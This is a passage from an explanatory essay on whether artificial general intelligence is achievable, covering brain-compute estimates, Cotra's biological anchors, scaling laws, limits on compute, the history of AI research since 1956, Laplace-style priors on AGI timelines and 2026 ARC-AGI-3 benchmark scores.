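An H100 does about 10^15 operations per second at 16-bit precision, a common format for AI, and cost about $26,000 in 2025. By Carlsmith's central figure, that is about one brain's worth of computing for the price of a car. Colossus 2 does about 1.5×10^21. How many brains that amounts to depends on which estimate is right:

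| FLOP/s to match one brain | H100s needed | Brains that Colossus 2 could match |
|---|---|---|
| 10^14 (Moravec) | 0.1 | 15 million |
| 10^15 (Carlsmith's central figure) | 1 | 1.5 million |
| 10^17 (top of his main range) | 100 | 15,000 |
| 10^21 (he thinks more is unlikely) | 1 million | 1.5 |

The table compares only arithmetic. Moravec also estimated the brain's memory at 100 terabytes, counting one byte for each of 100 trillion synapses. An H100 has 80 gigabytes, so holding that much in the chips' own memory would take 1,250 of them, at a cost of over $32 million. Brains also use much less power, roughly 20 watts each, so the electricity for Colossus 2 could run about 47 million brains.

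Moravec predicted in 1998 that 10^14 instructions per second would cost about $1,000 in the 2020s. At the end of 2025, $1,000 spent on AI chips bought an average of about 9×10^13 operations per second at 16-bit precision. Instructions and 16-bit operations aren't quite the same, but the forecast was very accurate for one made 27 years ahead.

Moravec's prediction was accurate only about hardware. IBM's Roadrunner supercomputer passed 10^15 FLOP/s in 2008, ten times what Moravec thought a brain needs, but nobody knew how to program it to do what a brain does. Moravec had expected supercomputers to be too valuable to spend on AI research, which is a fair defense of his prediction. But chips would have become faster and cheaper whether or not AGI is achievable, because people also wanted them for games, phones and weather forecasts, so the hardware trend on its own has a likelihood ratio close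 to 1. It does remove one objection to AGI, that nobody could ever afford enough computing to match a brain.

### Biological anchors

Hardware that can run a program may be far too limited to create it by training. Carlsmith gives the example of an image-recognition network that uses about 10^10 FLOP to classify a picture but took a billion times as much to train.

Ajeya Cotra tried to estimate the training cost of an AI that would change the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Her draft report of 2020, *Forecasting TAI with Biological Anchors*, used facts about biology as reference points, or anchors. The simplest is the computation a brain does while growing up:

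human lifetime = 10^15 FLOP/s × 10^9 seconds (about 32 years) = 10^24 FLOP

Cotra gave this anchor little weight, partly because machine learning was much less efficient than a child. At the other extreme she put the cost of rerunning evolution, at about 10^41 FLOP. Most of her weight went on anchors in between, which assume a neural network that does about as much computing per second as a brain, and then ask how much practice it would need:

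training cost = FLOP/s to run the network × seconds per lesson × number of lessons

A "lesson" here is how long the network acts before it gets feedback on how well it did. Suppose the network runs at 10^16 FLOP/s and needs 10^13 lessons. If a lesson lasts one second, as it might when predicting the next word, training takes 10^29 FLOP. If it lasts 12 days, as it might when running a small project, training takes about a million times more. These inputs are illustrative, but they show why Cotra's estimates covered so many orders of magnitude.

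She then projected how much computing a developer could afford as budgets grew, chips got cheaper and algorithms improved. Her median date for when a developer could afford the required amount was about 2050. In 2022 she moved her personal median to about 2040, partly because she now thought training on short lessons might be enough.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing writer on AI risk, argued in 2021 that the whole method was unsound. He thought a brain and a future AI would use computation so differently that the brain's consumption is almost no guide to the AI's. This is a serious objection to Cotra's dates but a weaker one to the claim that humans will eventually build AGI, because designers who don't have to imitate the brain may need less computation than it uses.

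The inputs to her model have since moved faster than she assumed. She expected the price of computing to halve about every two and a half years, which means computing per dollar would grow 32% a year, but Epoch AI measures 49%. She also assumed slower progress in algorithms than most later estimates. Taken literally, the lifetime anchor was too low for the methods of the time, since training runs passed 10^24 FLOP by 2022 without producing AGI. Colossus 2 could perform 10^24 FLOP in 11 minutes at full speed, but would take about two trillion years to reach 10^41. Sarma and colleagues think trends in computing have some predictive value, but want independent experts to stress-test the influential models that use them.

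Cotra's model can't prove that AGI is achievable because it assumes, at least for its central estimates, that enough training of a large enough network will produce it. Whether that is true depends on how ability grows with computing, which researchers have only partly measured.

### Scaling laws

A scaling law is a formula, fitted to measurements, that relates a model's error to its computing, data and parameters. Parameters are the numbers that training adjusts. A language model's error measures how badly it predicts the next token, or piece of text. Developers usually report this error as a "loss", which is lower when the model gives a higher probability to the token that actually comes next.

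Jared Kaplan and colleagues, in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), found that this error fell smoothly as models grew, in some cases over more than seven orders of magnitude. Multiplying the computing by ten lowered the loss by about 11%. Two years later Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind, in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, found that developers had been making models too large and training them on too little text. They fitted this formula:

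loss = 1.69 + 406.4 / N^0.34 + 410.7 / D^0.28

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens in the training data. The 1.69 is error that scaling cannot remove, because text is partly unpredictable.

DeepMind's Gopher had 280 billion parameters and trained on 300 billion tokens. The formula gives it a loss of about 1.99. Chinchilla, which the team trained to test its theory, had only 70 billion parameters but 1.4 trillion tokens:

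loss = 1.69 + 0.08 + 0.16 = 1.93 or so

The two models took a similar amount of computing, and Chinchilla did better, as the formula predicted. Making Chinchilla ten times larger and giving it ten times the data would take 100 times the computing and lower the loss to about 1.81. This means the typical probability it gives to the correct next token would rise from about 14% to 16%. A later replication found errors in how the team had fitted the constants, so the decimals aren't reliable, but the general pattern has held up well.

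The formula predicts error on text, not skill at arithmetic, planning or medicine, and no level of error corresponds to AGI. A small fall in error could come from slightly better spelling or from starting to be able to follow an argument, and only the second would matter much for AGI.

The same gap makes disappointing models hard to interpret. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* describes how GPT-4.5, a very large model OpenAI released in 2025, was widely considered a disappointment and added to talk that scaling was dead. Epoch AI estimates that it took about three times as much computing as GPT-4 Turbo. Hoffmann's formula implies that tripling the computing removes only about 15% of the error that scaling can remove, so GPT-4.5 could have followed the formula exactly and still disappointed its users.

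### Do abilities appear suddenly?

In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues listed dozens of tasks on which small language models did no better than guessing but larger ones suddenly did well. They called these abilities emergent, and said that nobody could have predicted them by extrapolating from smaller models. If that is right, what models can do can change abruptly even when they follow a smooth scaling law.

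Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues replied in 2023 that many of the jumps came from the way researchers scored the tests. Suppose a task requires ten digits and a model gets no credit unless all ten are right. If it gets each digit right with probability p, independently of the others:

chance of a correct answer = p^10

If a model has an independent chance p of getting each digit of a ten-digit answer right, and the answer counts only when every digit is correct, its average score is p^10. As p rises from 50% to 80%, the score rises from 0.1% to 11%, and at 95% it is 60%. The model improves steadily on each digit while its score appears to jump. When Schaeffer and colleagues gave partial credit, many of the jumps reported in language models' scores became gradual.

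This explains why a jump can appear without any sudden change inside the model. But users often need all ten digits, and a bridge calculation with only nine correct may be useless. Zhengxiao Du and colleagues also found in 2024 that on some tests, even with smoother scoring, models do no better than guessing until their error in predicting text falls below a threshold.

So today's models failing at a task isn't strong evidence that larger ones will never do it. The dispute also gives no general reason to expect missing abilities to appear. Researchers only notice a threshold after a model has crossed it, and a list of abilities that emerged leaves out the ones that didn't.

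### Better algorithms

Developers also find ways to get the same result with less computing. Anson Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 that the computation needed to reach a given error on text had halved about every eight months, an almost threefold gain each year. Estimates of the yearly gain published in 2025 ranged from about threefold to about 60-fold.

The range is wide partly because the estimates measure different things. Some measure how much computing a developer needs to reach a fixed level of error in predicting text. Others measure how much is needed to match an earlier model's test scores, so they also include gains from better data and extra training after the main run. A small model can also learn from a large model's answers, and an estimate that leaves out the computing used for the large model will overstate the gain.

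The highest figures can't describe a lasting trend. At 60 times a year, the compute needed to reach a given level of performance would fall by a factor of nearly 800 million in five years. A single H100 could then train a model like GPT-4 Turbo, which took about 2×10^25 FLOP, in under half a minute. At three times a year, the compute needed would fall by a factor of 243 over the same period, which is large but believable.

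Prices show a similar trend. *The Price of Progress* (2025) found that the cost of reaching a given score on tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and software engineering has fallen by a factor of 5 to 10 each year. Some of that fall came from cheaper hardware and economic forces, so it does not directly measure improvements in algorithms. Epoch AI estimates that the cost has fallen by a factor of 9 to 900 each year, depending on the level of performance.

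Progress in algorithms is better evidence about whether AGI can be built than cheaper chips are, because it reduces the computing AGI would require instead of just making more available. This progress could also continue after hardware stops improving. But it might slow down, because researchers need computing to test new algorithms and some methods only help very large models.

### Computing at answer time

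Until 2024 developers put most of their effort into training. In September of that year OpenAI released o1-preview and o1-mini, the first "reasoning models", which write out long chains of working before they answer. These models can do better on a hard problem by spending more computation on it. Epoch AI combines many tests into a single index of ability, and finds that the best score has risen by 14 points a year since reasoning models appeared, compared with 6 a year for models that don't reason this way.

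Another method is to try many times. If a model solves a problem in 5% of attempts, and its attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of 100 is right is:

1 − 0.95^100 = 99.4%

Real attempts are less independent than this, because a model tends to repeat its mistakes. The method also needs a way to recognise the right answer. A programmer can run the code, and a mathematician can check a proof by computer, but nobody can quickly test 100 business strategies. If the model has no chance of solving a problem, extra attempts don't help.

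Computing used when a model answers weakens the link between the size of a training run and what the system can do, so progress may continue even if training runs stop growing. It may also improve training, because developers can train the next model on the current model's successful attempts. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the capacity to run AI agents, which carry out tasks in many steps, grew 4.6 times in a year, while raw computing capacity grew 2.6 times.

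### Power, chips and memory

None of these trends can continue forever. If the largest site's demand for power doubled each year from one gigawatt, after nine years it would exceed the average electricity use of the United States. The computers in the 99 data centres that Epoch AI tracks can already draw a combined 15.7 gigawatts, more than New York City's peak demand. Epoch AI projects that the largest site in January 2028 will be Meta's Hyperion, with 3.7 million H100-equivalents. Growth from Colossus 2 to that level would mean a doubling about every 11 months instead of every seven.

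Chip factories are another constraint. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from about sixfold in 2023. If supply keeps growing at that rate, training runs can't grow fivefold a year for long, because a run that used 2% of the supply would need all of it within six years. The leading companies' computing power has grown faster than the supply because they have taken a larger share of it, and Epoch AI expects this to become harder within a few years.

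Developers have also lengthened training runs by about 40% a year. Instead of starting a run that would take more than about nine months, they would generally do better to wait for better chips and methods. Epoch AI expects the longest runs to reach that limit around 2027. Longer runs account for about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018, so once runs stop getting longer, developers would need to add chips faster to keep compute growing at the same rate.

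Limits on memory speed can leave much of a chip's computing power unused. When a language model writes a reply, the chip has to read the model's parameters from memory for every token. An H100 can read its full 80 gigabytes about 42 times a second. If a model with one-byte parameters fills that memory and serves one user, the chip does less than 1% of the arithmetic it can do. Serving many users at once uses more of the chip's computing power. Epoch AI found that in 2025 the supply of this fast memory, and of the packaging that joins it to the processor, limited production of AI chips more than the supply of processors did.

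### Text and the physics of computation

Pablo Villalobos and colleagues estimated in 2024 that people have put about 300 trillion tokens of usable text on the public internet. Hoffmann and colleagues' results suggest about 20 tokens for each parameter, and training takes roughly six FLOP per parameter per token. A run that used all the text once would therefore have 15 trillion parameters:

training computation = 6 × 1.5×10^13 parameters × 3×10^14 tokens ≈ 2.7×10^28 FLOP

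That is about 50 times the compute used to train Grok 4, and training runs would reach it in two and a half years if they grew five times a year. Developers can train on the same text about four times before the benefit fades, which would allow a run around 16 times larger still. They can also use video, text written by other models, and practice on problems that a computer can check. But a shortage of text is mainly a problem for current methods. A child learns to talk from fewer than 100 million words, around a hundred-thousandth of what large language models train on, so learning from much less is possible.

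Physics also limits how little energy a computer can use. In 1961 Rolf Landauer showed that erasing one bit of information must release a minimum amount of heat, about 3×10^-21 joules at body temperature. A brain running on 20 watts can therefore erase at most about 7×10^21 bits a second. Carlsmith uses this limit as a rough ceiling on the brain's computing because he assumes that matching the brain shouldn't take more operations than the number of bits it can erase. He doesn't consider the argument conclusive.

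An H100 chip uses 700 watts to do 10^15 operations per second, so each operation takes over 200 million times Landauer's minimum energy for one bit. Each operation involves many bits, so the room for improvement is smaller than that. Ho and colleagues estimated in 2023 that chips of the present kind could become at most about 200 times more energy-efficient. Going much further would probably need a different kind of device.

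### A slower route or a permanent barrier

Most of these limits affect how fast developers can increase computing power. If growth fell from fivefold a year to 20% a year, a further thousandfold increase would take 38 years instead of a little over four. Anyone who had forecast AGI for 2030 would have to revise the date drastically. The slowdown would also leave more time for something to prevent humans from ever building AGI, but it would give no new reason to think AGI unachievable.

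Limits on computing would rule out AGI permanently only if AGI required more computing than people could ever supply. Physics alone is unlikely to set the requirement that high, since a brain manages on 20 watts and one childhood's experience. A particular method could still require too much. By Hoffmann's formula, halving the error that scaling can remove takes about 90 times as much computing. If AGI needed one more halving, current trends could supply enough computing within a few years, but ten halvings would multiply the requirement by more than 10^19, which no foreseeable supply of chips or electricity would cover. Developers would then have to find a method that learns more from each example, as children evidently do.

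## The record of AI research since 1956

More computing power helps only if people know how to use it. Researchers have been trying to make computers think since the mid-1950s. Their work has stalled for long periods and many of their predictions have failed, but they have also built machines that do things experts had called out of reach. Each stall, failed prediction and success should have changed a careful observer's confidence that AGI will be built, though usually by less than it changed opinion at the time.

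### The first programs

Artificial intelligence got its name from *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence* (McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues, 1955), a plan for ten people to work for two months in the summer of 1956. McCarthy and his colleagues conjectured that people could in principle describe every feature of intelligence precisely enough for a machine to simulate it. They wanted machines to use language, form abstractions, solve problems that only humans could then solve, and improve themselves, and they hoped for a significant advance on at least one of these that summer. The proposal contained hopes and no results, so it should not have changed anyone's estimate of whether humans will eventually build artificial general intelligence. The lack of a thinking machine by the end of the summer was evidence only against the idea that the problem was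 easy.

The first programs gave observers more evidence. Dreyfus reviewed them for RAND in *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (1965). The Logic Theorist, by Allen Newell, J. C. Shaw and Herbert Simon, proved 38 of 52 theorems from *Principia Mathematica*, which derives mathematics from logic. It used heuristics, rules of thumb for choosing which steps to try. In 1957 Simon predicted that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion, prove an important new theorem and write music that critics admired.

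The Logic Theorist was evidence that machines could do some kinds of reasoning, and it should have raised confidence in AGI a little. But the logician Hao Wang then wrote a program that used no heuristics and proved all 52 of the Logic Theorist's test theorems in under five minutes. The theorems were evidently easy for a machine, so proving them was weaker evidence about thought in general than Herbert Simon, one of the Logic Theorist's creators, believed.

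Other early successes were hard to extend. A geometry program proved some school theorems, and in 1960 its creator wrote that hardly any expert doubted machines would prove interesting theorems about numbers within three years, but they did not. Newell, Shaw and Simon's chess program lost to a ten-year-old novice in 1960. Five American government agencies spent about $16 million on machine translation in the decade after the first mechanical dictionary. The logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel explained that researchers had quickly solved many problems, but these were the simplest, and the few that remained were very hard.

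Many of these programs worked by searching through possibilities, whose number explodes as the search gets deeper. A chess player has about 35 legal moves in a typical position:

positions four moves ahead = 35^4 ≈ 1.5 million

positions eight moves ahead = 35^8 ≈ 2.3 trillion

An observer in 1965 should have given up on Simon's timetable, but she had much less reason to doubt that AGI would ever exist.

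### Lighthill and the funding collapses

In 1972 Britain's Science Research Council asked the mathematician James Lighthill for an outsider's view of AI research. His survey appeared in the *Lighthill Report* (Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues, 1973) with comments from other scientists. McCarthy pointed out in *Review of "Artificial Intelligence"* that Lighthill was an expert on fluids who claimed no previous acquaintance with AI.

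Lighthill accepted that some specialised programs worked. DENDRAL inferred the structure of molecules from laboratory measurements, because its makers had given it a great deal of detailed chemical knowledge. Terry Winograd had written a program that could discuss coloured blocks on an imaginary table in ordinary English. But Lighthill thought the combinatorial explosion would prevent anyone from extending Winograd's methods to a much wider subject, and that a general-purpose program seemed "as remote as ever".

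In his 1973 review of AI research, James Lighthill reported that some scientists had written to him that an all-purpose intelligence was possible in the 1980s and that machines might surpass humans by 2000. He thought it unrealistic to expect even highly general learning systems in the twentieth century. He was closer to the truth than they were, but his predictions about particular tasks were less accurate. He wrote that handwriting recognition "appears completely out of reach". By the late 1990s, American banks were using neural networks to read millions of cheques a day.

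The psychologist Stuart Sutherland replied in the same volume that the practical and biological work Lighthill approved of could hardly flourish without the basic research he condemned. The funders sided with Lighthill, and British institutions largely lost confidence in AI for almost a decade. American support for machine translation had already shrunk after the National Academy of Sciences published a critical review in 1966.

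Lighthill's evidence should have lowered confidence in general-purpose search programs. The funding cuts themselves were not evidence about what machines can do, and they made the slow progress that followed less informative, since a field that loses its funding will progress slowly whether or not its goal is achievable.

Funding returned in the 1980s for expert systems, programs that apply hundreds or thousands of rules taken from human specialists. Digital Equipment Corporation used one to choose the parts for customers' computer orders, and it saved the company millions of dollars a year. But the rules were expensive to maintain, and the programs failed badly on cases their developers hadn't foreseen. The market for specialised AI computers collapsed in 1987, and funding fell again.

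Expert systems were good evidence that narrow AI could be useful. They were also a fairly thorough test of whether people could produce general intelligence by writing down what experts know. The results should have made an observer think this route much less promising. They should also have lowered her confidence in AGI, by an amount that depended on how many other routes she thought there were.

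### From chess to language

Deep Blue beat world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, forty years after Herbert Simon predicted that a computer would be champion within ten. It examined about 200 million positions a second and scored them with a formula designed largely by people. Lighthill had said of earlier chess programs that people supplied the intelligence and the computer contributed speed. That was still mostly true of Deep Blue, so its victory was weak evidence that humans will eventually build AGI.

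Go was harder to win through computing speed, because a typical position allows about 250 legal moves and nobody had a good formula for judging positions. In 2016 DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, by four games to one. It used neural networks, trained on human games and on games against itself, to suggest moves and estimate who was winning. A successor, AlphaZero, learned chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi to a superhuman standard from the rules alone. AlphaZero should have raised confidence in AGI more than Deep Blue did, because one method worked for three games without human expertise in playing them.

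Image recognition improved sharply in 2012, when a neural network won a contest to identify what photographs from ImageNet showed. Allowed five guesses per photograph, it failed on 15.3% of them, compared with 26.2% for the next best entry. By 2015 the winning network failed on under 4%, while a person who had practised the task failed on about 5%.

Researchers had worked on neural networks since the 1950s, and most had abandoned them at some point. The methods of 2012 were largely refinements of ones from the 1980s, run on much faster chips with far more labelled pictures. The earlier disappointments were therefore weaker evidence against neural networks than they had seemed. Observers should be slower to conclude from a stall that a method has failed for good, although this history doesn't help predict which failed methods will revive.

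Language models were a larger step towards generality. Before them, developers usually built or retrained a system for each task. In 2020 OpenAI's GPT-3 could translate, answer questions and do simple arithmetic when given a few examples in its prompt, though it had been trained only to predict text. AGI would have to do nearly everything, so one program that does many tasks passably is better evidence that humans will build it than a collection of programs that each excel at a single task.

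### Dreyfus and the man in the tree

Dreyfus thought that AI researchers misjudged their progress. In each part of the field, he wrote, early success on easy tasks was followed by optimism and then by diminishing returns. Researchers assumed that progress would be continuous and that they only had to keep going. Dreyfus replied that by this reasoning the first man to climb a tree could claim progress towards the moon. Bar-Hillel called the mistake the "first-step fallacy".

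The warning is sound, because a partial success doesn't show that the rest is possible unless the rest is more of the same. Dreyfus thought it wasn't, because people notice what matters in a situation without listing the possibilities. A chess player, for example, sees that one part of the board looks dangerous, and only then starts to calculate. Dreyfus argued that a digital computer can't do this because it has to handle everything as separate, unambiguous pieces. Seymour Papert, in *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus* (1968), replied that Dreyfus was treating his own inability to imagine an algorithm as a reason to think that none existed.

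AI research since 2012 supports part of Dreyfus's case. Go programs became world-class only when they could judge a whole position at a glance, roughly as he said human players do. Image recognition and translation also improved quickly once developers stopped writing out the rules. But all of these systems run on digital computers, and Dreyfus had said that such work would need entirely different machines. In a later essay, Hubert Dreyfus and his brother Stuart distinguished AI based on logic from a rival school based on statistics and modelled on the brain. His charge of stagnation was mainly true of the first school, and the successes since 2012 came mainly from the second.

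The pattern he described also became less common. Developers extended the same general method from photographs to speech, translation, Go and the shapes of proteins, and its results kept improving as they added data and computing power. Self-driving cars are the best recent example of the older pattern. Prototypes drove well by 2010, and developers promised cars for everyone within a few years, but handling rare and confusing situations took far longer than they expected. Driverless taxis eventually opened to the public, in a few cities at first.

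None of this proves that language models will lead to AGI. They could keep improving and still fall short, and nobody can measure the remaining distance. Dreyfus compared AI research to alchemy and to climbing a tree to reach the moon, but he noted that people did eventually turn lead into gold and touch the moon after they gave up those methods. His comparisons suggest that some method could produce AGI. His argument gives much more reason to doubt a particular method than to doubt that any method will ever succeed.

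### Abilities that critics ruled out

Dreyfus sorted activities by how well he thought digital computers could handle them. He considered translation, riddles and the recognition of varied patterns intractable, and expected only limited success at chess and Go. Lighthill was similarly pessimistic about handwriting, ordinary speech and robots that coordinate hand and eye. Their doubts, from 1965 and 1973, have mostly turned out to be wrong:

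| Ability | Doubted in | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Chess at the highest level | 1965 | Deep Blue beat the world champion in 1997 |
| Go at the highest level | 1965 | AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol in 2016 |
| Recognising varied patterns | 1965 | Neural networks became good at it after 2012 |
| Translation that depends on context | 1965 | Good enough for most everyday text by the late 2010s |
| Riddles | 1965 | Language models solve many of them |
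| Reading handwriting | 1973 | In use at banks by the late 1990s |
| Understanding ordinary speech | 1973 | Common on phones by the late 2010s |
| Human-level hand-eye coordination | 1973 | Still stands outside controlled settings |

GPT-5 still lacked long-term memory storage in 2025. Other supposed limits on AI have not been disproved because nobody knows how to test them. In 1950 Turing listed things people said no machine would ever do, including falling in love and enjoying strawberries and cream.

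The table is evidence that confident claims about what machines will never do have a poor record. But it is weaker evidence for AGI than it appears, because most of its entries are tasks with a clear right answer or a clear winner. Critics choose such tasks because everyone can agree on the result, which is also much of why developers find them easier to train for. Running a school or settling a family quarrel has no score, so machines could fall short at such things for a long time without anyone producing a clear test to prove it.

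### Moravec's paradox

Hans Moravec observed in the 1980s that computers could match adults on intelligence tests or at draughts, yet had great trouble seeing and moving as well as a one-year-old. He explained this pattern, known as Moravec's paradox, by noting that evolution has been improving sight and movement for hundreds of millions of years, while abstract reasoning is recent. On his account, people see without effort because much of the brain is devoted to sight, and they find logic hard because little of the brain is specialized for it.

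If he is right, the early researchers started with the tasks that looked most impressive but were easiest for a machine. A program that proved theorems seemed close to human intelligence, but it lacked abilities that would be harder to build, such as the perception and movement a mathematician needs to walk to her office. Lighthill reported that even an octopus's coordination was formidably difficult to engineer.

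Moravec's paradox has weakened since 2012, because machines became good at recognising objects before they could reason well in words. Physical movement has improved more slowly, probably because the internet contains vast amounts of text and pictures but hardly any record of what a hand feels as it ties a shoelace. The paradox may also partly reflect what researchers choose to discuss, since nobody remarks on tasks that are easy for both people and machines. Its main lesson for AGI is that how hard a task feels to people is a bad guide to how hard it is to build a machine that can do it. A machine that passes an exam may therefore still lack the abilities that are hardest to build.

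### Why solved problems stop counting

People tend to stop calling a problem a test of intelligence once a machine has solved it. Researchers call this the AI effect and often complain about it. In an early example, some programs imitated how investment managers chose shares, and Dreyfus replied that this merely showed the work was simple and stereotyped enough to formalise.

Some of this is reasonable. People who are good at chess usually have other abilities too, so before 1997 it was natural to expect a machine that could beat Kasparov to do many other things. Deep Blue couldn't, and people correctly concluded that chess doesn't require general intelligence.

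If someone discounts every success in AI after it happens, no success can count as evidence against their view. They can avoid this by saying beforehand how much a success would matter. Doing so would also restrain enthusiasts, who tend to announce that a test proves general intelligence and then forget the test when a narrow program passes it.

### Seventy years without AGI

Researchers have worked on AGI since 1956, and there is no agreed case of success by the broad definition. Some people say AGI arrived in 2026, but the calculation here is based on the assumption that they are wrong, and it counts all seventy years as failures.

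In the eighteenth century Pierre-Simon Laplace asked how likely the sun is to rise tomorrow, for someone who knows only that it has risen every day so far. His rule of succession treats each day as a trial with the same unknown chance of success, and starts by considering every chance from 0% to 100% equally likely. For an event that has failed to happen n times in a row, the rule gives:

chance of success next time = 1 / (n + 2)

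After seventy years without AGI, the chance of AGI in the next year would be 1 in 72, or about 1.4%, under Laplace's rule of succession. The rule adds one imagined success and one imagined failure to the observed record.

In *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines*, Davidson (2021) applied Laplace's rule to AGI and found that it gives absurd results. He defines AGI as software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, for no more than a human would cost. If each year counts as a trial, the rule implies that someone in 1956 should have given AGI a 50% chance of arriving in the first year and a 91% chance within ten years. The answer also depends on the length of a trial. If each month counts as one, the ten-year chance rises to 99%.

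Davidson keeps the method but changes the starting point. Ambitious research projects seldom succeed in their first year, so he looked at other technologies that a serious field had set out to build, and at ones that transformed work and society. From these he judged that the chance of AGI in the first year was somewhere between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100, with 1 in 300 as his central figure. That is like having already seen one success and 299 failures:

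chance of success next year = 1 / (300 + n)

After seventy failures, this gives a chance of 1 in 370, or about 0.27%. That is only slightly below the original 1 in 300, because seventy failures add little to the 299 that the observer started with. Davidson calls his priors "semi-informative" because they use some common sense about research but ignore any evidence of how close AGI is.

A commenter on the LessWrong post *Grokking Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines* objected that AGI has no clear "first trial", let alone one with a sensible probability. Davidson acknowledges that the simple model's constant yearly chance is unrealistic, since AGI was surely likelier in 1970 than in 1957. He also tried models in which AGI needs several separate breakthroughs. These gave much lower chances in the early years, but after about fifty years their estimates were within a factor of two of the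 simple model's, provided both gave the same chance for the first century. The simple model is therefore usable for rough work, though the choice of 1 in 300 as the first-trial probability is still largely a judgement.

### Certain by assumption

Both methods imply that AGI will eventually arrive. To find the chance that it fails every year for seventy years, multiply the chances of failure in each year. Nearly everything cancels:

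Laplace: 1/2 × 2/3 × 3/4 × … × 70/71 = 1/71, or 1.4%

Davidson: 299/300 × 300/301 × … × 368/369 = 299/369, or 81%

The chance that AGI has still not been built after n years is 1/(n + 1) or 299/(299 + n), depending on the starting assumptions. Both shrink towards zero as n grows, so the chance of eventual success approaches 100%. This follows from the starting assumptions rather than from evidence about AI, because both give no weight to the possibility that the yearly chance is exactly zero. Any chance above zero leads to success if people can keep trying forever. With a first-year chance of 1 in 300, the cumulative chance of success takes about 30,000 years to reach 99%, and a defeater could end the effort before then.

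Suppose instead that an observer in 1956 thought there was a 20% chance that AGI is impossible, meaning that no amount of trying would ever produce it. Her odds of impossible to possible were 1 to 4. If AGI is impossible, seventy failures were certain, so the likelihood ratio is 1 divided by the chance of seventy failures if AGI is possible.

With Laplace's uniform prior on the yearly chance:

likelihood ratio = 1 ÷ 1/71 = 71

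odds after = 1/4 × 71 = 71 to 4

probability that AGI is impossible = 71 / 75 ≈ 95%

With a first-year chance of 1 in 300:

likelihood ratio = 1 ÷ 299/369 ≈ 1.23

odds after = 1/4 × 1.23 = 1.23 to 4

probability that AGI is impossible = 1.23 / 5.23 ≈ 24%

The same seventy years make one observer almost sure that AGI is impossible and hardly affect the other. The formula gives these results for other starting points:

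| Chance of AGI in the first year | Chance of 70 failures if AGI is possible | "Impossible" rises from 20% to |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 (Laplace) | 1.4% | 95% |
| 1 in 10 | 11% | 69% |
| 1 in 100 | 59% | 30% |
| 1 in 300 | 81% | 24% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 93% | 21% |

Anyone who expected AGI within a few years of 1956 should now seriously doubt that it will ever come. But that expectation was unreasonable from the start, and even the Dartmouth group hoped only for a significant advance in their first summer. For someone who began with a more sensible estimate, seventy years without AGI is weak evidence that it will never come. The evidence will get stronger if the failures continue. For someone who began with a first-year chance of 1 in 300, the probability that AGI is impossible would reach 52% after a thousand years of failure.

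### Why years are a poor unit

Counting years gives 1957, when a handful of people worked on AI, the same weight as 2026, when companies spend hundreds of billions of dollars on it. Davidson projected that the number of AI researchers would grow by 11% a year until 2036. If research effort had grown at that rate since 1956, it would now be about 1,500 times its original level, and almost two-thirds of all the work would have been done in the last ten years. Actual growth was less smooth because funding collapsed twice, but most of the effort is certainly recent. Many of the seventy years without AGI therefore included little research.

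Davidson also counted trials by percentage growth in total research effort, or in the computing used in the largest AI systems. Going from a thousand researcher-years to two thousand therefore counts as much as going from a million to two million. He used percentages because nobody knows even roughly how much work AGI needs. His central estimate of the chance of AGI by 2036 was 4% when he counted years, 8% when he counted researcher-years and 15% when he counted computing.

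Changing the unit can also strengthen the case against AGI. AI research grew faster than a typical field, so it has used up more of these trials than you would expect from its age, and its failure so far is slightly stronger evidence. Davidson found that the probability that AGI is impossible usually rose a little more with these units than with years, and in a few versions based on computing it rose a lot.

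If each percentage increase in total effort counts as a trial, the number of future trials also depends on whether yearly effort keeps growing. In the 11% example, total effort doubled nearly fourteen times in seventy years. If yearly effort then stayed at its present level, total effort would double only about three more times in the next seventy years, even though people would do seven times as much work as in all previous years combined.

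## How present AI systems do on tests

Developers mostly use benchmarks to measure how much AI systems can now do, which a count of the years since 1956 leaves out. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which lets people compare AI systems with one another and sometimes with humans.

A test score is direct evidence only about the tasks in the test. Concluding that a system is good at mathematics because it solved 42 of 43 problems assumes that the problems are typical of mathematics and that the system wasn't trained on them. Concluding that it has general intelligence assumes much more, because a machine can have one ability, such as Deep Blue's skill at chess, without the other abilities that go with it in people.

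### ARC-AGI-3

The ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit co-founded by the AI researcher François Chollet, makes puzzles that are easy for people but hard for machines. Its third benchmark, introduced in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), is a set of turn-based games without instructions. The player has to work out the rules, including what counts as winning, by trying moves. The foundation has published 25 of the games and keeps others hidden for scoring.

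People have solved every game, though not every player solved all of them. The score also depends on efficiency. At launch, The Decoder reported, the foundation compared each AI with the second-best of ten human players and squared the result:

score for a level = (human player's moves ÷ AI's moves)²

An AI that finished every level in ten times as many moves would score 1%, so a low score can result from using too many moves as well as from failing to finish levels.

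Scores rose very quickly in 2026:

| Model | Developer | Tested | Score in ARC Prize's own set-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Anthropic | March | 0.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | by July | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | July | 7.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | July | 30.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | September | 62.7% |

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) gives Astra a second score, 99.9%. The scores come from different harnesses, which are the programs that show the model the game and pass back its moves. With the standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to keep. The other harness preserves the model's reasoning from one request to the next and condenses long conversations. OpenAI had argued for these features in July, in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark*. With them, GPT-5.6 Sol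 solved all six levels of a game in which no leading model had got past the first level.

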